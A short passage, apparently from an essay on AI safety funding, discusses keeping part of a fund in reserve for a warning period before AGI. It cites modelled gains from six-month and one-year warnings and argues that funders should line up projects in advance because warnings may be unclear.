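Funders can also keep some money for the period just before AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a clear warning six months before AGI, with a tenth of the fund available to spend in that time, made success 36 percent more likely than with no warning. A year's warning, with a fifth of the fund available, made it 56 percent more likely. These results assume that the funder recognises the warning and has something useful to buy. Sarma and colleagues doubt that any single event will be so clear. AI systems have already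 passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and none of these events changed policy much. A funder with a reserve should therefore line up projects and people in advance, so that it can start spending before everyone agrees that the warning is real.
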